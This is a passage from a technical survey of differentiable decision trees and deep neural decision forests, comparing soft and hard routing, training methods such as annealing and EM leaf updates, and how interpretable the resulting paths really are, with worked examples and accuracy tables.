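Hard routing, choosing the most probable leaf, and averaging over all leaves usually give the same prediction when one path dominates. If a leaf has a path probability above 0.5, every branch leading to it must also have a probability above 0.5, so hard routing reaches that leaf, and no other leaf can be more probable. With a path probability of 0.9, for example, a leaf determines the averaged prediction whenever its top class leads every other class by more than about 0.11, whatever the other leaves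 contain. One can therefore measure, for each input, how well a path explains a soft tree's output.

### How much hard routing costs in practice

Shen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *Growing Deep Forests Efficiently with Soft Routing and Learned Connectivity*, argue that soft trees have a richer representation because both branches contribute to the output. One of their forests also drops the requirement that the two branch weights sum to one. It reached 98.6% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.3% for the version that kept the requirement, but used about twice as many parameters. Its branch weights are also no longer probabilities of taking one path or another, so it is even harder to say which path an image took.

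Some trained trees lose almost no accuracy when they switch to a single path. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, tried all three rules on ProtoTree, an image classifier whose splits check for learned visual parts. On pictures of cars, averaging and the most probable leaf both reached 86.58% accuracy, and hard routing reached 86.43%. This suggests that most pictures had one dominant path.

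Others lose a lot. *NBDT* (2020) arranges a trained network's classes in a tree and, under hard routing, sends an image at each node to the child that its features most resemble. The results depend heavily on whether training took the tree into account:

| Images | Original network | Hard routing, ordinary training | Hard routing, with a loss for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.32% | 94.50% |
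| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 57.63% | 74.29% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 39.57% | 61.60% |

Even with the extra loss, hard routing did worse than soft routing. Oddly, a loss aimed more directly at hard routing made it worse, with only 58.89% accuracy on TinyImageNet.

Averages can also hide failures in individual training runs. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) compared soft and hard versions of adaptive neural trees, which have small networks at their split nodes. On one set of sensor data, switching to hard routing lowered the mean accuracy over ten runs from 84.20% to 76.36% and raised the standard deviation from 0.27 to 10.32 points. With a spread that large, some runs must have lost far more than eight points. On MNIST nothing changed, but those trees had only about two split nodes.

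*Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) includes an experiment that helps explain why the difference in error between soft and hard routing varies so much. The model has one split and two linear experts, and its hard version is exactly right by design. The soft version uses the same experts but divides the split's score by a number called the temperature before applying the sigmoid, so a lower temperature makes the split sharper. For inputs whose scores lie within two temperatures of the boundary, the less likely branch still gets at least 12% of the weight. As the temperature fell, the soft version's extra error shrank almost exactly in proportion to the share of such inputs, with a correlation of 0.998. The extra error therefore depends on how many inputs land near a boundary, and a deeper tree has more boundaries.

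### Training trees for hard use

If a soft tree ends training with few undecided inputs, converting it to a hard tree should change its predictions little. Annealing, which gradually lowers the temperature, can help achieve this. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) wanted small trees that engineers could use to decide when to repair a bridge. They first tested their method on 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes, using a soft tree with 63 split nodes and 64 leaves. After training, they replaced every sigmoid with a threshold and every leaf distribution with its most likely class.

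| Temperature during training | Soft tree | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

A low temperature from the start nearly closes the gap, but the tree learns badly because the sigmoid is then almost a step function, with little usable slope. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training avoids both problems. The resulting hard tree is more accurate than the soft tree trained at a fixed temperature of 1. It is still less accurate than an ordinary network of about the same size, which reached 97.80%, so annealing removed the loss of accuracy from hard routing but not the loss from using a tree.

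Another approach keeps the tree's decisions hard throughout training and approximates only the gradient. A straight-through estimator uses the hard decision to compute the output, then calculates the weight updates as if the decision had been smooth. Marton uses it to train trees whose splits each test a single variable. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) also selects one expert in the forward pass and uses a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The paper argues that soft routing lets several experts contribute to each prediction, whereas an expert that has to make the whole prediction must specialize. Jacobs and colleagues chose their loss function in 1991 for much the same reason.

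Panda and colleagues object that a straight-through estimator computes one function but optimizes another. Their alternative, DTSemNet, is a neural network exactly equivalent to a hard oblique tree. Each split node computes a score, negative for left and positive for right. Each leaf then adds the absolute scores of all the split nodes, except those on its own path that would send the input the other way.

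Suppose the root's score is −2, the left node's is 1 and the right node's is 3. The absolute scores total 6. The input goes left and then right, and the leaf it reaches gets the full 6. Its neighbor gets 5, because the left node's 1 is subtracted. The root's 2 is subtracted from both leaves on the right, and the right node's 3 is also subtracted from one, so they get 4 and 1. The leaf that hard routing would reach always has the highest total, because it is the only one with nothing subtracted. The totals change smoothly enough for ordinary gradient descent, and the trained network converts back into a hard tree with identical predictions.

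The equivalence is this simple only for classification. For regression, where each leaf holds a linear formula, Panda and colleagues start by blending the four highest-scoring leaves and reduce the number to one during training. On a data set with 384 features, this method had a typical error of 1.09, compared with 1.45 for a straight-through estimator. It also spread the examples over more of the tree. In one run, 20 leaves received more than 180 examples each, compared with 8 leaves for the straight-through estimator.

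Converting a trained tree's oblique splits into single-variable ones can also change its output. The method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) keeps only the feature with the largest weight at each node after training. Suppose a node sends an input right when 0.6a + 0.5b is above 0.4. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the sum is 0.57 and the input goes right. If b is dropped and the threshold stays the same, the sum is 0.12 and the input goes left. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), Marton, Grams and colleagues showed that such conversions can badly damage a controller that had worked well. They avoid the problem by training the single-variable tree directly.

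*Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) keeps the averaging but adds a penalty when an input's weight is spread over many leaves, so that a reader has fewer paths to examine. On the CIFAR-10 images, the penalty raised the accuracy of the smallest tree tested from 58.62% to 60.58%. In the largest tree, at depth 8, accuracy fell from 67.54% to 66.14% and the weight became only a little more concentrated, so the penalty helped a reader least in the tree with the most paths.

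### What counts as a short path

As Lipton pointed out, a tree can have short paths even when nobody could read the whole tree. A ProtoTree that classifies 200 bird species has roughly 200 split nodes, but an image passes through about eight of them on average. Nauta and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model without a tree, which compared every image with 2,000 learned parts.

Hardening a soft tree often leaves unnecessary splits. Moayyedi and Yang remove splits whose weights have shrunk to nearly zero, merge neighboring leaves that predict the same class, and look for splits on the same path that contradict each other. For example, if one split requires x + y to be above 5 and a later one requires it to be at most 0, no input can satisfy both, so everything beyond the second split on that path can be removed. They found many unreachable nodes even when every split still used its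 features.

More complicated splits also shorten a tree. In *Literati* (2026), each split can use a more flexible function than a single threshold. On one data set of rice grains, trees allowed slightly more complexity per split needed 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of threshold trees with 40. Panda and colleagues report that their oblique tree for a simulated moon landing had 32 leaves, while VIPER, which copies a network's behavior into a tree with single-variable splits, produced one with over 1,300.

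Splits can also have more than two branches. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) found that four-way splits gave the shortest average paths, 3.09 decisions, but increased the number of leaves to 23.3 without a clear gain in accuracy over three-way splits. The paper uses path length as a rough measure of the effort needed to follow one prediction, and the number of leaves as a rough measure of the model's overall size, but notes that neither is enough to show that people can interpret the tree.

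That caution matters most for oblique trees. In a depth-8 tree on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, a path has eight decisions, each a weighted sum of all the pixels, for a total of 6,272 weights. The path is short only if a person can grasp each weighted sum as a whole, which depends on the premise that individual decisions are understandable.

### A tree of bigots

A path that ends at an expert leaf shows only which expert made the prediction. Frosst and Hinton replaced the experts with fixed leaves and called the result a hierarchical mixture of bigots, because each leaf gives the same output for every input.

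Each split node i in their tree has a set of weights w_i, which they call a filter, and a bias b_i. The probability of going right is

p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i))

where σ is the sigmoid and β is one over the temperature, which they added to avoid very soft decisions. Each leaf ℓ stores one learned number per class, and a softmax turns these into its distribution Q_ℓ. All the splits and leaves train together by gradient descent, on a tree whose size the designer has chosen in advance.

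The loss compares each leaf separately with the target and weights the result by the leaf's path probability P_ℓ:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk

Here T_k is the target probability of class k, and Q_ℓk is the probability that leaf ℓ gives it. (The equation printed in the paper puts another logarithm around the sum. Since the sum is negative, that must be a mistake, and the formula above follows the paper's description in words.)

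In the three-class example, if the correct class is A, this loss is 0.68. The cross-entropy of the averaged prediction would be only 0.60, because the high probability leaf 2 gives to A offsets the lower probabilities from leaves 1 and 3. Frosst and Hinton's loss prevents this offsetting, which suits a tree that will use one leaf at a time. It also makes each leaf easy to interpret. If the splits stay fixed, the best distribution for a leaf is the average of the training targets, weighted by each example's path probability for that leaf.

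Training tended to stall when a node sent almost everything to one side, since the sigmoid is nearly flat there and gives almost no gradient. To prevent this, Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for unbalanced splits. Let α_i be the average probability of going right at node i, with each example weighted by its probability of reaching the node. The penalty is

C = −λ Σ_i [0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i)]

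where λ sets its strength. An even split contributes 0.69λ, and a split of 95 to 5 contributes 1.52λ. Even splits make less sense further down, where a node may only have to separate two classes of unequal size, so they halved the penalty at each level. Lower nodes also see few examples in each training batch, so they averaged α over a longer stretch of training there. Both changes improved accuracy considerably.

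On MNIST, a depth-8 tree trained on the labels reached at most 94.45% accuracy, while a convolutional network reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton then distilled the network into the tree by training the tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities. This raised the tree's accuracy to 96.76%, closing about half the gap. Since they used the most probable leaf, the tree could make at most 256 different predictions across the whole test set.

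The results on other data were mixed. For Connect4, a game in which players drop pieces into a grid to line up four, the tree predicted the outcome from a board position with 78.63% accuracy without distillation and 80.60% with it. An earlier tree of the same depth, trained by gradient descent, had reached 76.50%. On a dataset of the 26 letters described by simple measurements, distillation raised the accuracy of a depth-9 tree from 78.0% to 81.0%, far below the 95.9% of the networks it was distilled from.

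Frosst and Hinton also looked at the filters in the Connect4 tree. The first filter separated games with pieces on the edges of the board from games with pieces in the center, and they concluded that these are two distinct types of game that develop differently. This is a good example of what people hope to get from such a tree, which is a statement about the problem that nobody built into it. However, they based the conclusion on their interpretation of a picture of the weights and didn't test it on actual games.

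More recent training methods have recovered much of the accuracy using only the labels, without a teacher. Panda and colleagues' hard trees, which also have constant leaves, reached 96.16% on MNIST and 82.03% on Connect4 at depth 8, and 89.19% on the letters at depth 10. These are separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but the eight-point gain on the letters suggests that part of the earlier deficit came from poor training rather than from constant leaves.

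### What constant leaves cost

Li and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 photographs to test the effect of the leaves directly. They trained a large binary tree with constant leaves, removed its rarely used branches, and built three versions with the resulting structure. One had a linear classifier in each leaf, and the other two had constant leaves. They fitted the constant leaves by backpropagation along with the rest of the model in one version, and by a separate optimization in the other. All three versions started from the same initial weights, except for those in the linear classifiers.

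The tree with expert leaves was much more accurate than the other two, even though its structure came from a tree with constant leaves. The tree that learned its constant leaves by backpropagation was the least accurate.

Their explanation is that constant leaves regularize the model too strongly, restricting what it can learn. Every routing decision has a large effect on the final answer, because nothing after the last split can correct a mistake. Averaging the leaves doesn't remove this restriction, since it only blends their distributions. If no leaf gives a class a probability above 0.7, the tree can't either. Experts don't have this limit, so an image can take a strange route and still get the right answer if the expert at the end can recognize it.

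But that freedom also means the routes don't have to be meaningful. When Li and colleagues let the structure of an expert tree develop from a larger tree, it often collapsed into a single branch, which is an ordinary classifier with no decisions. This was the most accurate model in the comparison. The experts had made the paths unnecessary, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain an expert tree by its paths, although the result comes from only one data set and one family of small networks.

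An expert leaf can still be readable if the expert is simple. In Panda and colleagues' regression trees, the explanation of a prediction is a path followed by a linear formula. For their data set with 384 features, five weighted sums choose the leaf and a sixth produces the answer. The path selects the formula, which may contain most of the explanation.

Constant leaves don't guarantee a sensible tree either. When Li and colleagues retrained their constant-leaf tree from a different starting point, the accuracy was lower and none of the groups of classes at its inner nodes matched a recognizable category. The first run had partly separated animals from other things, a result they describe as luck. Both runs used the separate optimization for the leaves, which Li and colleagues took from deep neural decision forests.

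## Deep neural decision forests

Li and colleagues borrowed their method for fitting constant leaves from the deep neural decision forest (dNDF), probably the best-known design that puts decision trees inside a deep network. In *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015) replaced the final softmax layer of an image classifier with a set of soft-routed trees. The paper won the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of a major computer vision conference. The dNDF's trees follow nearly the same equations as an HME, but there are many trees instead of one, and they act on features that a deep network learns. Both changes were meant to improve accuracy, but they also make the model harder to interpret.

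### How the trees fit onto a network

In an ordinary classifier, each output unit of the last layer computes the logit of one class. In a dNDF, each output unit n computes a score f_n for one split node, and a sigmoid turns this score into the probability of going left:

d_n(x) = σ(f_n(x))

For example, scores of 0.41, 0.20 and 2.94 give the probabilities of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.95 in the earlier two-level tree. The units now control splits instead of representing classes. The designer assigns units to splits arbitrarily before training starts, and the assignment stays fixed.

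Each leaf ℓ holds a constant distribution, in which class y has the probability π_ℓy. The tree averages its leaves, weighted by their path probabilities μ_ℓ:

P(y | x) = Σ_ℓ μ_ℓ(x) π_ℓy

The forest then takes the plain average of its trees' predictions. The trees can share the whole backbone, but each has its own splits and leaves. Without hidden layers, the scores are weighted sums of the raw inputs, and Kontschieder and colleagues call the result a shallow neural decision forest.

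### Training the leaves and the network in turn

The loss is the cross-entropy of a tree's averaged prediction, unlike Frosst and Hinton's later loss, which scores each leaf separately. Training alternates between the leaves and the network, and each pass through the data has two stages:

1. Set every leaf to a uniform distribution, compute the path probabilities of the training examples with the current network, and apply the leaf update repeatedly. Twenty rounds were enough in all the experiments.
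2. Divide the data into random batches. For each batch, pick one tree at random and take a gradient step on its splits and the backbone, leaving the leaves alone.

The leaf update has no step size to choose. It gives each leaf the following distribution:

new π_ℓy = (leaf ℓ's total responsibility for examples of class y) / (its total responsibility for all examples)

The responsibilities come from the old leaf values, as in an HME. Computing them is the expectation step of EM, and the division is the maximization step. Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht (2019) derive the same update explicitly as EM in *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests*.

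A tree with one split and three training examples illustrates the leaf update. Two examples belong to class A and go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. The third belongs to class B and goes left with probability 0.2. Both leaves start at 0.5 for each class, so each leaf's responsibilities equal its path probabilities. The left leaf's new value for A is (0.9 + 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.88, and the right leaf's new value for B is 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.62. In the next round, the responsibilities also depend on how well each leaf predicted each example, and the two values rise to 0.97 and 0.78.

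The first round gives exactly the leaf that minimizes Frosst and Hinton's loss. Later rounds make the leaves more extreme, because they increase a leaf's responsibility for the examples it predicts well.

With the splits fixed, the loss is a convex function of the leaf values, so the update can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. This guarantee doesn't extend to the network's weights. Kontschieder and colleagues fitted the leaves to all the training data, rather than one small batch, because poor leaf values greatly harm the final prediction. On their largest data set, they instead used batches of 100,000 images and updated only the selected tree's leaves.

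### The same error signal as in an HME

The rule for the splits looks unlike anything in an HME at first. For one training example, let A_left and A_right be the total responsibilities of the leaves on either side of split n. Kontschieder and colleagues give the slope of the loss with respect to the split's score as

∂L/∂f_n = d_n · A_right − (1 − d_n) · A_left

Write A_n for the responsibility of the node itself, which is A_left + A_right. Replacing A_right with A_n − A_left gives

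d_n · A_n − A_left = A_n · (d_n − A_left / A_n)

Inside the parentheses, d_n is the probability of going left before the correct class is known, and A_left / A_n is that probability once the class is known. Jordan and Jacobs call these the prior and the posterior. Their gradient rule for an HME gate also multiplies this difference by the node's responsibility. The sign is reversed because they increase the log likelihood, whereas dNDF training decreases a loss.

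In the two-level example, the root sends the input left with probability 0.6, and the branches have responsibilities of 0.743 and 0.257. The slope at the root is 0.6 × 0.257 − 0.4 × 0.743 = −0.143. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so this matches the HME's correction of 0.143 towards the left branch. At the left node, the dNDF formula gives 0.55 × 0.645 − 0.45 × 0.099 = 0.31, which again matches the HME's correction with the sign reversed. The calculation uses only the probability that each leaf gives to the correct class, so replacing the example's experts with constant leaves that have the same values produces the same slopes.

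An HME multiplies this number by the raw inputs and uses the result to adjust only the gate's weights. In a dNDF, the number is multiplied by the features from the last hidden layer, and backpropagation then carries the correction down through the backbone, so the features change to suit the splits. Kontschieder and colleagues describe the backbone's task as reducing uncertainty about where to route each input.

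| | HME | dNDF |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Softmax of weighted sums of the inputs | Sigmoid of one output unit of a deep network |
| Leaf | Expert, usually linear | Constant distribution |
| Tree's output | Average weighted by path probability | Average weighted by path probability |
| Error signal for a split | Node responsibility × (posterior − prior) | The same, with the sign reversed |
| Leaf training | Weighted refit of each expert | Weighted class shares |
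| Features | Given | Learned with the tree |
| Number of trees | One | Many |

Kontschieder and colleagues mention HMEs among the earlier tree-structured models and say they lacked learned representations and an ensemble. These two features and the constant leaves are the main differences in the table.

### What the forests achieved in 2015

Kontschieder and colleagues first tested the trees without a deep network. They compared these shallow forests with alternating decision forests, an earlier method that trains hard trees while keeping track of the whole forest's loss. The shallow forests had lower error on four of five data sets, and three of the differences were statistically significant. On letters described by simple measurements, their error was 2.92%, compared with 3.52% for alternating decision forests. On MNIST, their error was higher, at 2.80% compared with 2.71%.

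Adding a backbone made a much larger difference on MNIST. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, had an error of 0.9% with its ordinary softmax layer. Replacing that layer with ten trees of depth 5 reduced the error to 0.7%, which is about 20 fewer misclassified digits in the test set of 10,000. Most of the improvement over the shallow forest therefore came from the learned features.

The main test was on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The usual measure at the time was top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's top five predictions. The baseline was a modified GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network with softmax layers at three depths. Replacing each softmax layer with a forest of ten trees of depth 15 reduced the top-5 error from 10.02% to 7.84%. An ensemble of seven such networks reached 6.38%, compared with 6.67%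 for the best earlier GoogLeNet result, which used seven networks, each applied to 144 crops of every image.

The forest version was trained on batches of 100,000 images and the baseline on batches of 50, so the forests may not account for the whole improvement. Kontschieder and colleagues credit them with all of it because nothing else in the architecture changed. The 7.84% is also an average over all three forests, and the forests are very large, so their size might have improved accuracy instead of their branching. The comparison shows that a network ending in trees could compete with the best image classifiers of 2015, but not how much of its accuracy came from the tree structure.

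Kontschieder and colleagues plotted the output of every split for every validation image after 100, 500 and 1,000 passes through the data. The splits sent many images down both branches early in training, but by the end their outputs clustered near 0 and 1. The average entropy of a random sample of leaves also fell during training, which indicates that the leaves became more specialized. The maximum entropy is 9.96 bits, for a leaf that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability.

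They concluded that each image reaches only a few leaves with any real probability, and planned to use this to save computation. It would also make it easier to explain a prediction by a path. However, the plots are weak evidence for a single dominant path because they count every split equally, including the vast majority that an image has almost no chance of reaching. A path's probability is also the product of the probabilities at its splits, so it can be low even when each split strongly favors one branch. Splits that give their preferred branch a probability of 0.95 or 0.99 would both look decisive in a histogram of split outputs, but a path through 15 of them would have a probability of only 0.46 in the first case and 0.86 in the second.

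### What a person could read in a forest

Kontschieder and colleagues argued for their model on its accuracy and did not present the forest as an explanation of its predictions. It is too large to serve as one. Hehn and colleagues count 1,023 splits in a tree of depth 10 from the 2015 experiments, so depth counts levels of splits, as it does for the credit tree. A tree of depth 15 therefore has 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 splits and 32,768 leaves, and the 30 such trees in the ImageNet model have 983,010 splits in total. (If depth counted the leaves as a level, each tree would still have 16,383 splits.)

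Each split takes a weighted sum of 500 randomly chosen features, so the splits have about 490 million weights in total. With hard routing, a single prediction would use far fewer, but explaining it would still involve 30 paths, 450 decisions and 225,000 weights. The features also have no names. The MNIST forest is far smaller, with 310 splits, and a digit passes through 50 of them under hard routing.

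Averaging several trees can make a forest's prediction hard to explain, even when each tree routes the input to a single leaf. Suppose a forest has two trees. The leaf reached in the first tree gives class A a probability of 0.55 and class B 0.45, and the leaf reached in the second gives C 0.55 and B 0.45. The average is 0.275 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.275 for C, so the forest predicts B, which neither tree would predict alone. Neither path explains this prediction, although each fully explains its own tree's.

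*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025), which compares different kinds of rule-based models, counts random forests as less interpretable than single trees because, although every tree follows rules, the decision comes from a weighted vote. The problem is hard to avoid, because the differences between trees that make a forest accurate also give the reader several explanations of the same prediction.

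*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) agrees that ensembles lose interpretability, but points out that Tree-SHAP can still calculate each input feature's exact contribution to a random forest's prediction. This is a different kind of explanation because it leaves out the sequence of decisions. Tree-SHAP was also designed for hard splits on single features. A version for dNDFs would have to handle soft, oblique splits, and it would calculate the contributions of the backbone's unnamed features.

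Keeping only one tree can lower accuracy substantially. *Transferring Tree Ensembles to Neural Networks* (Siu, 2019) adapted the dNDF to tabular data and made its trees easier to read by sharpening the routing and reducing each split to a single variable. One tree with at most 32 leaves correctly classified 66.2% of a set of diseased soybean plants, while a boosted ensemble of 100 trees, in which later trees correct the errors of earlier ones, reached 93.6%. The ensemble also raised accuracy from 64.4% to 83.2% on forest-cover data and from 79.7% to 86.0% on census records. Siu's single tree was the best of three single-tree methods on four of the seven data sets, so poor training alone probably doesn't explain these gaps.

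### Tracing a split back to the pixels

One way to interpret a split on unnamed features is to ask which pixels affect it. Li and Cheng (2019), in *Visualizing the Decision-making Process in Deep Neural Decision Forest*, calculated how much a split's routing probability s would change with a tiny change in each pixel:

decision saliency map = ∂s / ∂x

The map has one value per pixel and can be displayed as an image. For each test image, Li and Cheng followed the most probable path through the tree and drew a map for each split along that path, labeled with the probability of reaching that split. The maps show how the important regions change from one decision to the next.

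A single tree of depth 9, which has 511 splits, avoided the ensemble problem. Its accuracy was 99.3% on MNIST and, depending on the backbone, 92.4% or 93.4% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The MNIST result equals that of the ten-tree forest from 2015. The tree and the forest use different backbones, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a dNDF with good features may not need many trees.

In Li and Cheng's examples, the routing was very decisive and usually depended more on the object than on the background. The highlighted regions sometimes varied a lot along a path, and they took this to mean that the network uses different parts of the image at different splits. In one case, the model misclassified a dog as a bird, and its routing was uncertain. Li and Cheng also used a sequence of small forests to locate 66 landmarks on faces. The splits in these forests were decisive too, and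 the maps showed which parts of the face influenced them.

Li and Cheng's classification examples are a few randomly chosen images, which don't test whether the maps are right. A map also shows which parts of an image a split is sensitive to, but not which features it tests for. If the dog's head is highlighted, the split might be responding to its ears, its color or the texture of its fur.

The gradient also makes confident splits look weak, which matters for decisive trees. The slope of a sigmoid is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for an undecided split but only 0.0099 for a split with a probability of 0.99. Two splits that depend on the pixels in the same way can therefore have maps that differ 25-fold in strength. The pattern within a map is still informative, but its strength relative to other maps is not.

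### Hard trees trained from end to end

Hehn and colleagues objected to the routing in a dNDF because it has to evaluate every path for every input, which gives up one of the main advantages of trees. They wanted to keep the joint training but end up with hard trees, mainly for efficiency and partly because hard trees are easier to interpret.

The trees are soft during training and hard at test time. A steepness factor γ, which multiplies each score before the sigmoid, starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 after each pass. This increase sharpens the splits, as the falling temperature does in Moayyedi and Yang's later experiments.

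They train with EM. After computing the responsibilities, they hold them fixed, set the leaves as in a dNDF and adjust the splits by gradient steps. The first gradient step has the same direction as the dNDF's, because the EM objective and the original likelihood have the same gradient at the current weights.

They also grow the tree one split at a time, splitting only where the examples still belong to different classes, and then adjust the whole tree together. This connects the method to older ways of growing trees. As γ becomes very large, maximizing the likelihood amounts to minimizing the entropy of the leaves, with each leaf weighted by the number of examples it receives. For a tree with a single split, this is the entropy criterion that many greedy algorithms use.

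The saving in computation was large. Hehn and colleagues compared their forests with the shallow forests from 2015, using the same number of trees and the same maximum depth:

| Data | Splits evaluated per input, soft forest | Splits evaluated per input, hard forest |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 71,610 | At most 700 |
| USPS digits | 102,300 | At most 1,000 |
| MNIST digits | 81,840 | At most 800 |

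The soft forests were more accurate on the letters and the USPS digits, but the hard forest was more accurate on MNIST. After 45 passes per split, the rising steepness increased the hard forest's validation accuracy on the letters from 84.7% to 95.5%, but lowered it on MNIST from 98.1% to 97.4%.

The experiments with single trees are more relevant to interpretability. In some of them, the splits acted directly on the pixels, so Hehn and colleagues could display each split's weights as an image. These images looked like noise at first. When the researchers added a penalty on the squared differences between the weights of neighboring pixels, the weights formed recognizable shapes, and accuracy did not fall.

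On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, one split showed trousers and sent matching images to a leaf that predicted trousers. Another did the same for dresses. A third separated coats from pullovers and shirts, but it showed an upper-body garment that Hehn and colleagues could not identify. They chose some of the displayed splits for their interesting patterns, so the proportion of readable splits is unknown. The method also needs inputs that form an image, and the final features of a deep backbone often have no such layout.

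They also tried a tree with more powerful splits, each containing its own small convolutional network. The tree had only ten leaves, roughly one per digit, and could be short enough to read because the networks did most of the computation. It classified 98.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly under hard routing, whereas a standard random forest of 100 trees reached 96.79%. When this tree misclassifies a digit, it is easy to find the split that sent the digit the wrong way, but harder to find out why, since each split has about 5,400 weights.

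Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, do not train the tree and the backbone together. They call soft trees black boxes, because every input uses every weight, and object that hardening such a tree after training greatly reduces its accuracy. Hehn and colleagues' results on the letters suggest that gradual sharpening can prevent much of that loss.

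Their alternative keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary trained network and replaces the remaining layers with a hard oblique tree trained to imitate them. A penalty pushes weights to zero, so each split uses only some of the features. With LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST, the tree had 12 leaves and 1,298 nonzero weights, compared with 59,134 weights in the layers it replaced. Its test error was 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the original network's. Restricting each split to one feature made the tree less accurate and too large to understand. A CART tree built this way needed 5,567 nodes and still had an error of 23.4%.

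This tree is small enough to study split by split. Separating sneakers from bags takes 32 of the 400 features, for example, but separating coats from shirts takes 193. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán looked at the part of the image that each feature depends on. The split between sneakers and bags relied heavily on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has empty space. They then took a picture of an oddly shaped bag that the model had classified as a shoe and drew in the missing corner. Both the tree and the original network classified the edited picture as a bag. This is only one picture, but it tests a prediction that came from reading the tree. The saliency maps and weight images above include no such test.

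### Recent uses and their claims

Researchers still use these forests, many for reasons unrelated to interpretability. *On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests* (2025) puts soft trees on a deep network to handle classes missing from the training data, and cites smoother decision boundaries and less overfitting as advantages. *Federated learning for the pathogenicity annotation of genetic variants* (2025) includes among its models a shallow neural decision forest, intended to combine learned features with a tree's way of dividing up a problem.

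Other papers do claim interpretability. *An efficient intrusion detection system for IoT security using CNN decision forest* (2024) gives three reasons for using a dNDF instead of an ordinary convolutional network: interpretability, complex decision boundaries and the benefits of an ensemble. But using an ensemble works against interpretability. *A Multi-Head Attention Soft Random Forest for Interpretable Patient No-Show Prediction* (2025) makes the claim in its title. Its model combines soft trees in a random forest, so a reader has to follow many paths in each of many trees.

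Even in a very small tree, a highlighted path can explain little of a prediction. *QDSP* (2026) uses a soft tree of depth 3 as one component of a model that predicts death or cerebral palsy in infants with very low birth weight. In one case, the model correctly predicted a bad outcome with a probability of 0.9997. The diagram for this case highlights the most probable path, which *QDSP* describes as a dominant tendency rather than the route the case took. The leaf at the end of that path has a probability of 0.170, compared with 0.125 if the probability were divided evenly among the eight leaves of a full tree of depth 3.

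The highlighted path therefore accounts for about a sixth of the routing. If the prediction were an average of constant leaves, the leaves would all have to agree almost perfectly to produce 0.9997. Any path with a substantial probability would then have given nearly the same result, so the highlighted path would explain almost nothing. If other parts of the model produced the certainty, the path would be an incomplete explanation because it omits them. *QDSP* also records how much each feature contributes at each split, which can show why the tree favored one branch there, but this does not make the highlighted path decisive.

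Some recent designs try to make the trees themselves more readable. Moayyedi and Yang point out that their soft tree can sit on top of other deep layers and still become a hard tree after training, which would turn a single-tree dNDF into a model with one path per prediction. *Arboreal Neural Network* (2026) describes a network that converts back into a decision tree without loss, so that a person can check its if-else rules. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) trains each split to depend mainly on a few features. Its reinforcement-learning results come from only two random seeds, and it leaves to future work whether the paths and dominant features help people understand the model faster.

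## Giving each decision a meaning: class hierarchies and prototypes

A short path to a constant leaf explains little if nobody can say what each split decides. This is a problem for a dNDF, whose splits act on unnamed features. One remedy is to group the classes, so that a split separates, say, animals from vehicles. Another is to tie each split to a small part of an image, such as a bird's red chest. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 use decisions written in words.

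### A tree made from the last layer

The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes each class's score using a separate vector of weights. Classes with similar vectors get similar scores on most images. In *NBDT*, Alvin Wan and colleagues used this similarity to turn the layer into a neural-backed decision tree.

They start with a trained network and scale its class vectors to the same length. A clustering algorithm joins the two closest vectors, then the next closest vectors or groups, until everything is in one group. The record of these joins is the tree. Every class has exactly one leaf, and every inner node stands for the group of classes below it. The node's own vector is the average of their vectors:

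n_i = (1/|L(i)|) Σ w_k

Here the sum runs over L(i), the set of classes below node i, and w_k is the vector of class k. At each split, the tree scores each child by applying the child's vector to the image's features, and a softmax turns these scores into branch probabilities. A class's probability is the path probability of its leaf. Each class has only one leaf, so averaging the leaves and picking the most probable leaf always give the same prediction.

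A group's score is the average of its classes' scores, so the network's ordinary outputs are enough to compute the whole tree. Suppose a network gives an image scores of 2.1 for cat, 1.9 for dog, 2.6 for car and −1.0 for truck, and the tree first separates animals from vehicles. The animals average 2.0 and the vehicles 0.8, so the image goes to the animal branch, even though car has the highest individual score.

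| Class | Score | Probability, flat layer | Probability, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Dog | 1.9 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Car | 2.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Truck | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

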